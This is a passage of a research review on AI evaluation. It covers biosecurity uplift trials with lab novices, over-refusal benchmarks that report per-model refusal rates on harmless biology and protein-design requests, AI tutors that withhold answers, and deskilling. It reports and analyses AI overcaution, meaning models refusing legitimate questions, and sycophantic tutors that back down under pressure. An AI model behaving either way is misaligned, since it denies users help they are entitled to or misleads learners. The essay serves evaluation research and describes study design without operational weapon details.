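Researchers disagree about how strong the evidence should be before they announce an effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a threshold of P < 0.005 for new causal claims, which reduces false alarms but makes missed effects more likely if the number of participants stays the same. Vaccaro and colleagues want safety trials to keep the usual 0.05 and recruit enough people for a 95 per cent chance of detecting a dangerous effect, because missing one would be worse than a false alarm. Their approach seems right for deciding whether to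 investigate a model further, while the stricter threshold suits a claim that other research will build on.

The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with a record of accurate forecasts. The median prediction was 12 per cent success without AI and 27 per cent with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30 and 40 per cent. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell slightly, from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, which is about right given how uncertain the result is.

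### What newer models change

Hong and colleagues suggest that laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to convey in text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people with AI became less convinced over the eight weeks that it was helping them. People who used the AI more did no better at growing cells.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis published by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans in November 2026, points to a different obstacle: the AI often gave bad advice. The reanalysis covers the part of the DNA task that people could do entirely on a computer, choosing which materials to combine and by what method. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials. But many of them had requested several options, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people began their last attempt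 with a combination and a method that could have worked.

Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41 per cent, whereas 12 out of 56 is 21 per cent. The manual work was therefore less of a barrier than it had seemed. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes and handle badly written questions better. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and succeeded at the same 41 per cent rate, about 32 per cent of the AI group would have completed the task, twice the actual share. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory.

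A repeat with current models would therefore probably find more uplift, although nobody can tell from old transcripts how much more. The forecasters expected little change, with a median prediction for the AI group of 7 per cent for a repeat in 2026 and 11 per cent for one in 2030. The reanalysis is a reason to think those figures are too low.

Trials like this have trouble keeping up with new models. According to METR, four new leading models came out during this trial, which cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. The same problem exists in medicine, where *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier. The METR account proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year and using them to check what the results of faster tests mean.

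Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting a new model's uplift from its scores on ordinary tests, using a formula fitted to past trials. So far, little data exists for fitting the formula. They list nine public evaluations of AI on harmful tasks, but only five give an uplift ratio, and only two of those five report how many people took part.

### Choosing people and safe tasks

An uplift trial needs a realistic comparison group, suitable participants and a task that is safe to attempt. Hong and colleagues let their comparison group keep its ordinary tools, as Vaccaro and colleagues' framework requires. Keeping AI out of those tools is getting harder, and the researchers had to block even the AI summaries in search engines. The framework also includes an AI-only condition, which is easy to run for a written task but would require a robot in a laboratory.

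Vaccaro and colleagues ask researchers to specify in advance how familiar participants are with the model, but give little guidance on how much science they should know. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) set both a minimum and a maximum for scientific education in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a framework developed at Amazon. Biology participants must have passed at least one relevant college course but not completed a degree in the field. Hong and colleagues instead limited laboratory experience. Both groups are called "novices", but an uplift ratio measured in one may not apply to the other, and neither ratio applies to trained biologists.

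The hardest choice is the task, because researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon. They need a safe substitute where the amount AI helps predicts how much it would help with the dangerous task. Vaccaro and colleagues propose scoring every task on features such as complexity, required expertise and tools, and calculating how similar any two tasks are. Researchers would then check whether AI helps by similar amounts on similar tasks.

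This plan is sensible but far from a working method. Researchers can't check a substitute directly without measuring uplift on the dangerous task, which is what they were trying to avoid. They can only test pairs of safe tasks and assume that the pattern extends to dangerous ones. The suggested minimum correlation is 0.25, which would leave about 94 per cent of the variation in uplift unexplained. In a worked example with illustrative inputs, the framework gives a substitute an 88 per cent chance of being good enough, but even a task with zero similarity would have a 68 per cent chance.

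Hong and colleagues' tasks were easier than real misuse in some ways, because the researchers supplied the materials and equipment, simplified some of the work and let participants do each task separately. But participants had only 156 hours and no human help, and someone determined to cause harm might have more time and help from others.

Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to register their plans before a trial and publish the scores of people alone, the AI alone and both together, with the ratio and its margin of error. They suggest that government AI safety institutes keep the plans in a restricted registry, so that reviewers can check a trial without making its methods public.

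### Uplift trials and learning trials compared

The term "uplift" causes some confusion. *Principles and Guidelines* notes that the research organisation RAND uses it for any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute uses it for help to people who intend harm.

Uplift trials and learning trials can start the same way. Contractor and Reyes describe an experiment at the University of Nottingham in which 572 students studied Esperanto with web browsing alone, with ChatGPT, or with ChatGPT and advice on using it to learn. An uplift trial could use nearly the same groups, but would let those with AI keep using it during the final test.

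The table gives invented success rates on a harmless laboratory exercise for people who practise with AI for several weeks. A second group also starts at 5 per cent, but practises with only the internet and reaches 16 per cent.

| Practised with AI (invented rates) | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Tested without AI | 5% | 12% |
| Tested with AI | 15% | 30% |

Each question about these people needs a different comparison.

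| Question | Comparison | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much does AI help a complete beginner? | 15% with AI, 5% without | Uplift ratio of 3 |
| Do people get better at working with AI? | 30% after practice, 15% before | Gain of 15 points |
| Have they gained ability of their own? | 12% after practice, 5% before | Gain of 7 points |
| Did practising with AI teach more than practising without it? | 12% after AI practice, 16% after internet practice | Learning effect of −4 points |
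| How far ahead are people who still have AI? | 30% with AI, 16% for the internet group | Lead of 14 points |

Hong and colleagues made the comparison in the last row. Its 14-point difference combines two effects. Having the AI at the test adds 18 points (30 − 12), and having practised with it takes away 4 (12 − 16). Over eight weeks, an AI could help people with each task but cause them to learn less than they would have alone, as the unrestricted chatbot did in the Turkish trial, and the two effects would partly cancel. There is no evidence that this happened in the laboratory, but the trial could not have detected it.

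In Gupta and colleagues' design, one group writes a plan without AI on the first day and revises it with AI on the second. The researchers count the improvement as uplift, but no group revised without AI, so people might have improved their plans on the second day anyway. The design does not measure learning either, because nobody works without AI after using it.

### Should ability that remains count as a risk?

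A skill that a person has learned is worth counting as a harm because nobody can withdraw it. A developer can block a user, strengthen a model's safeguards or withdraw the model. The METR account relies on this when it suggests that companies could release some models before a slow trial has finished and tighten the safeguards afterwards. But a person who has already learned the skill could go on using it, or teach it to others, without sending another message that a company might notice.

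In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, so biosecurity professionals rely too much on would-be attackers' lack of laboratory experience. If they are right, an AI that teaches those skills well could add to the risk even if it refuses every openly dangerous request.

Universities teach the same skills to biology students every year, and medicine depends on people who have them, so treating every gain in laboratory skill as harm would make an ordinary practical course look dangerous. The learning effect is a fairer measure because it includes only what AI adds to the practice people could do anyway. In the invented trial, people who practised with AI ended up more able than they began, but less able than those who had used the internet, so the AI added no lasting risk. A positive effect would matter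 only if it lasted, and would matter most on tasks close to the dangerous ones.

Hong and colleagues could have measured this by bringing both groups back to the laboratory some weeks after the end for sessions without AI.

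## Where learning measures and harm tests conflict, and where they support each other

A developer could keep its chatbot from teaching anyone dangerous laboratory skills by having it refuse every question about pathogens. The chatbot would get a perfect score on any test that counts only dangerous answers, but a student on a virology course would learn nothing from it. A tutor that withholds solutions can have a milder version of this problem, since students may dislike it or stop using it. But better learning can also reduce harm, because people need skill to notice mistakes when they check an AI's work.

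### Refusing dangerous questions and harmless ones

Researchers measure over-refusal by asking a model harmless questions that resemble harmful ones and counting how many it declines. OR-Bench, a 2025 comparison of 32 models, found that models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, as *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) notes.

Marshall and colleagues, most of them at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, applied the same idea to biology. Fifteen specialists wrote 398 requests that a model should refuse from general users and 144 harmless questions that it should answer. Many of the harmless questions are close to the boundary, such as those asking for commonly known information about a risky topic. Between April and July 2026, the researchers put every prompt to each of 52 models ten times. Three AI graders voted on whether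 the reply contained what the user had asked for, unless a company's filter had already blocked the request. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results on the same test for a newer model, Beam.

| Model | Dangerous requests answered | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | 23.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.5% | 21.3% |
| Beam | 35.4% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.4% | 2% or less |

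The practical effect of these two error rates depends on how many questions of each kind people ask. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 10,000 biology questions, 10 of them dangerous. At the rates in the table, Sonnet 4.6 would answer fewer than one of the dangerous questions on average and refuse about 2,370 harmless ones. Beam would answer three or four dangerous questions and refuse about 280 harmless ones. Choosing Sonnet over Beam would therefore prevent about three dangerous answers but add roughly 2,090 refusals of harmless questions.

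That trade could be worth making if one of those answers would help someone start an outbreak, but not if the same information is widely available in libraries. The example also exaggerates how much students would lose, because most of their questions are further from the boundary than the test's harmless questions. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 made most of their mistaken refusals close to the boundary.

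A developer can always improve one error rate by letting the other get worse, so some researchers combine the two. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave 19 models 47 sets of three protein-design requests. The requests in each set described the same task but had different targets, such as a human protein, a tuberculosis protein and a bacterial toxin. The researchers then calculated a score called Youden's J:

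J = share of high-risk requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

A model that refuses everything gets a J of 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a model that answers everything. Kimi K2.6 refused more requests overall than any other model, but its J was only about 0.04 because it refused 95.3 per cent of the high-risk requests and 91.5 per cent of the harmless ones. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.79, because it refused 81.7 per cent of the high-risk requests and 3.0 per cent of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor Opus 4.7 both refused every high-risk request, but Opus 4.5 refused 32.9 per cent of the harmless ones and Opus 4.7 refused 76.6 per cent, so J fell from 0.67 to 0.23.

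J gives both errors equal weight, which is hard to defend when one inconveniences a student and the other might contribute to an epidemic. The high-risk requests also described legitimate research, so refusing them was not clearly right or wrong. Weidener and colleagues work for the company Applied Scientific Intelligence and were mainly concerned with automated research, where a single refusal can stop a long series of steps.

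The two tests can also give very different results for the same model. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9 per cent of the harmless protein-design requests, but no more than about 2 per cent of Marshall and colleagues' harmless questions. The measured rate of over-refusal therefore depends heavily on which harmless questions the researchers choose. A student who asks how a virus copies itself may have no trouble with a model that often refuses to help redesign a human enzyme.

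A refusal can teach a student something. *EduGuardBench* (2025) gives its highest grade to refusals that explain why a request is wrong. For example, if a student wants to invent research data, the reply might explain how this would invalidate the work and suggest other methods. *EGS* (2026) reports that a safety system for educational chatbots raised the share of harmful student requests that were clearly refused from 32.67 to 63.87 per cent, which still left more than a third without a clear refusal. Both projects grade only the text of the reply, which does not show whether a student learned anything from it.

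### Withholding answers that students want

Tutors also withhold harmless answers. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) distinguishes this from a safety refusal, because the tutor could properly give the answer and the student knows it. The paper recommends setting the limit on help in ordinary program code instead of in the model's instructions, to stop students from talking the tutor into giving more. AI companies similarly put a separate filter around a model to block dangerous requests.

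In *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026), 54.9 per cent of surveyed students wrote that an AI tutor should never give the answer directly. But students may feel differently when they are stuck. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which half of 885 students switched off a tutor's restrictions when given the option.

In *Reflection-Satisfaction Tradeoff* (2025), programming students who had to reflect before getting an AI hint wrote more constructive reflections than those who reflected afterwards, but were less satisfied with the hints. This conflict between satisfaction and effort matters to developers who judge a tutor by its users' ratings. It would be a conflict between satisfaction and learning only if the extra reflection improved what students could later do alone.

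Few studies have measured both satisfaction and learning, and their results differ. Hou and colleagues cite a randomised study by Blasco and Charisi (2025) in which students rated a tutor that asked questions as less helpful than direct help, and learned no more from it. Technical University of Munich's *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* reports an experiment in which 275 students had a hints-only tutor, unrestricted ChatGPT or no AI. AI improved their work on the task, but understanding did not differ significantly between the groups. In both studies, withholding answers produced no measurable gain in learning to offset any annoyance it caused.

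*Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) found that an AI tutor could improve both. The study recruited 400 adults who had failed to write an equation for a simple fencing problem (for example, x + 2y = 200 for a three-sided enclosure). Everyone attempted three more problems. After each attempt, they got the correct answer, a general explanation, an explanation that also covered their own mistake, or a chat with the tutor. The tutor asked guiding questions and gave the answer only if the person had not found it after six replies.

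| AI tutor compared with the two explanation groups | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Harder versions of the practised problems, no AI | +0.24 |
| Interest in the session | +0.38 |
| Frustration | −0.39 |
| Belief that the session had prepared them well | +0.52 |

The researchers had predicted that the tutor would not improve learning and would make practice feel more burdensome. Both predictions were wrong, perhaps because most people who made a mistake eventually got past it. The tutor led them to a correct answer after 131 of 206 errors. This fits *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026), which found that students rate feedback as more helpful when it guides them to the next step than when it only identifies a mistake.

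The gain in learning is less certain than the gain in satisfaction. It only just reached statistical significance (P = 0.048), and it did not extend to two other kinds of problem on the same test. People with the tutor also practised for 13.3 minutes on average, about twice as long as the others, who might have caught up if they had spent the extra time on more problems. The test came straight after practice, so it did not measure whether the learning lasted. No group had a chatbot that would give answers on request, so the trial does not show that people prefer a tutor that asks questions to a chatbot that gives answers.

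The same trial shows why ratings can't replace a test. The three groups that got explanations or tutoring rated their feedback 0.45 SD more helpful than the group that saw only the correct answer did, but they did not score reliably higher on the test. A developer who relied on the ratings would have concluded that explanations help people learn.

Hou and colleagues tried to make withholding answers less frustrating by varying the amount of help. Their tutor starts by pointing to the decision the learner has to make. If the learner doesn't use that help, it adds a hint, then a contrasting example, and finally gives its answer to that one decision. Once the learner makes progress, it returns to the lightest help. In an experiment with 131 adults learning Python, this tutor caused less frustration than one that only asked questions. It gave away the full answer in one session in 16, while the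 question-only tutor, which was never supposed to do so, gave it away in one in six. The experiment did not examine what people could later do without AI, so the design still needs a test of learning.

### Results that arrive too late

A developer can collect a model's replies to Marshall and colleagues' 542 questions before release, but retention tests and uplift trials may finish after the model is out of date. The speed of a test therefore depends more on whether it examines replies or people than on whether it measures harm or learning.

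Even quick results can go out of date. Marshall and colleagues retested four models on 2 July 2026, weeks after the first test, using the same questions and grading.

| Dangerous requests refused | First test | 2 July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

Three of the models behaved differently than before, although none of the models' names had changed. Gemini improved while still answering harmless questions about as often, so companies can sometimes block more dangerous requests without refusing more legitimate ones.

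A developer can repeat this kind of test in a day or so, but a school can't repeat a term. If an AI tutor's behaviour changes in the fifth week of a 15-week trial, the final exam measures the combined effect of two versions. Researchers could avoid this by keeping one version throughout, but their results would apply to a version that other schools may no longer be able to use.

Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Long-term Measurements* that safety research needs long studies anyway, because most safety tests examine a model at one moment and so miss changes in users that build up over months. In their example, someone who shows signs of poor mental health ten times in one conversation may be curious, but the same signs once a week for ten weeks may indicate a growing risk, even though the amount of text is similar. They count the gradual loss of cognitive skills among the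 risks these tests would miss.

Each of the methods they review has a weakness. Controlled trials can show cause and effect, but people drop out, and most trials last only weeks. The examples they describe ran for 3 to 12 weeks and studied outcomes such as loneliness and emotional attachment, not skill. Records of ordinary use cover more people over longer periods, but they cannot show what caused a change, and AI companies hold most of them. Tests with simulated users are quick and put nobody at risk, but the users' behaviour becomes less realistic as the simulated period gets longer.

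Mitchell and colleagues also want developers to estimate changes such as deskilling from what users write, and to train models to avoid causing them. This would be quicker than testing people, but the estimates have the same weakness as OpenAI's conversation scores until someone compares them with later work done without AI. The researchers accept that the estimates need checking, and their paper argues for the approach but offers no new data.

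Late results are still useful, because schools and employers need to know whether months of using such tools left their students or workers less skilled. This is true even when the company has already replaced the model and the results can no longer inform the decision to release it.

### When human skill is a safeguard

If programmers can't check AI-written code well, as Shen and Tamkin feared, more faults get through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coding agent makes 1,000 faulty changes and an automated check catches 900. Reviewers who catch 80 per cent of the remaining 100 would let 20 through. If their skill fades until they catch only 60 per cent, they would let 40 through. An agent that made half as many faulty changes would bring that back down to 20, so a company has to track both the AI's error rate and the reviewers' skill.

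The clearest official rules on skill loss come from education. In January 2026, the UK Department for Education added a section on cognitive development to *Generative AI* (2025), its product safety standards for schools and colleges in England, telling suppliers to make every effort to limit "cognitive deskilling". Products should start with hints or partial steps, ask learners for input, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. They should also record when learners hand over their thinking, for example by pasting in text instead of writing an answer, and report this to teachers. The standards also cover harmful content and attempts to get around filters.

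These standards treat skill loss as a safety matter, but they regulate what a product does and don't set a level of unassisted performance that learners must reach. Suppliers must publish a plan with outcome measures and review dates, but they can choose the measures themselves. The evidence supports some of the rules better than others. Getting learners to try a problem first is sensible, but the Turkish students whose tutor withheld solutions did no better on the exam than those with textbooks. The standards also rule out complete worked examples by default, although people in *Coach not crutch* learned from seeing a good example. In *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, written on the day of the update, Davies (2026) suspected that many tools in schools would not yet meet the new standards.

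Anthropic takes a different approach in the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models. The constitution treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can simply provide the code, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve their own abilities. This approach respects what individual users want but does not fully address oversight. A programmer might be happy to lose the ability to debug while her employer and its customers depend on her to catch the AI's mistakes.

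The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set out which capabilities require extra safeguards, but none has a threshold for users' loss of skill. The thresholds that Marshall and colleagues describe concern chemical, biological and similar weapons, and in OpenAI's case also cyberattacks. The 2025 versions of the three frameworks also covered AI that speeds up AI research, and Google DeepMind's covered harmful manipulation.

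### Should safety evaluations include skill loss?

Several groups want a broader definition of safety. MIT Media Lab's *Towards Open Benchmarks for Human Flourishing with AI* describes an October 2025 workshop where 80 experts worked on ways to test AI's effects on people, including whether it builds skills or offers shortcuts that lead to deskilling. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) argues that a tutor fails a safety requirement if it starts to correct a student's mistake and then backs down under pressure, and that developers should test for this before release. Harm that builds up slowly across millions of users can be serious even if no single conversation looks dangerous, but a developer can currently pass every test in its safety framework without checking for it.

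The case against including skill loss rests on the purpose of those frameworks. When a model crosses a threshold, the company has to add safeguards or delay the release, so it needs a result in time and a clear idea of what would reduce the danger. Skill loss takes months to measure, depends on how people use the model and may be reversible, and stricter refusals would not necessarily reduce it. A single combined score could also hide a severe problem. A model that scores 95 out of 100 for teaching and 55 for refusing dangerous requests has the same average as one that scores 75 on both. Marshall and colleagues make a related argument for a narrow definition of dangerous information in biology, because broad filters can block legitimate science.

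The word "unsafe" can cause similar confusion. *SHAPE* (2026) defines a tutor's reply as unsafe if it gives a direct solution to a student who has not mastered every concept the question requires. The full solution to a quadratic equation that requires factorising is therefore unsafe for a student who can't yet factorise, but safe for a classmate who can. A protocol for making a dangerous virus, however, does not become safe once the reader understands it, and may be more dangerous as a result. *SHAPE* keeps its educational meaning distinct from general AI safety, but a headline count of "unsafe replies" that combined both kinds would mislead readers.

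Developers can avoid most of this confusion by measuring both kinds of harm and reporting them separately. Skill loss should affect a release decision when the developer's case for safety depends on people catching the AI's mistakes. The developer should then have to show that those people can still catch mistakes, by regularly testing them without AI help on work that contains planted errors. For a homework tutor, schools would learn more from a separate learning result than from a pass or fail on a safety test.

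### Measuring both on the same models

No study appears to have used the same models and real learners to measure the trade-off between preventing harm and helping people learn. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues scored helpful and harmful behaviour in the same ten models, but their ImpactBench used simulated users. The refusal tests compare dangerous and harmless questions but don't follow students. The tutoring trials do, but they don't test whether the tutor would answer a dangerous request.

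A trial on a university virology course could connect learning measures and harm tests. Researchers would give one model two versions of its biology filter. Both would block the most dangerous requests, but the stricter one would also refuse many harmless questions close to the boundary. The researchers would run Marshall and colleagues' test on each version, randomly assign students to one of them or to no AI for a term, and test everyone without AI some weeks later. If students with the stricter filter scored lower than those with the other, the difference would show how much the extra refusals had reduced their learning. If the two groups scored about the same, the students had probably found what they needed in lectures and textbooks, and a strict filter would be easier to justify.
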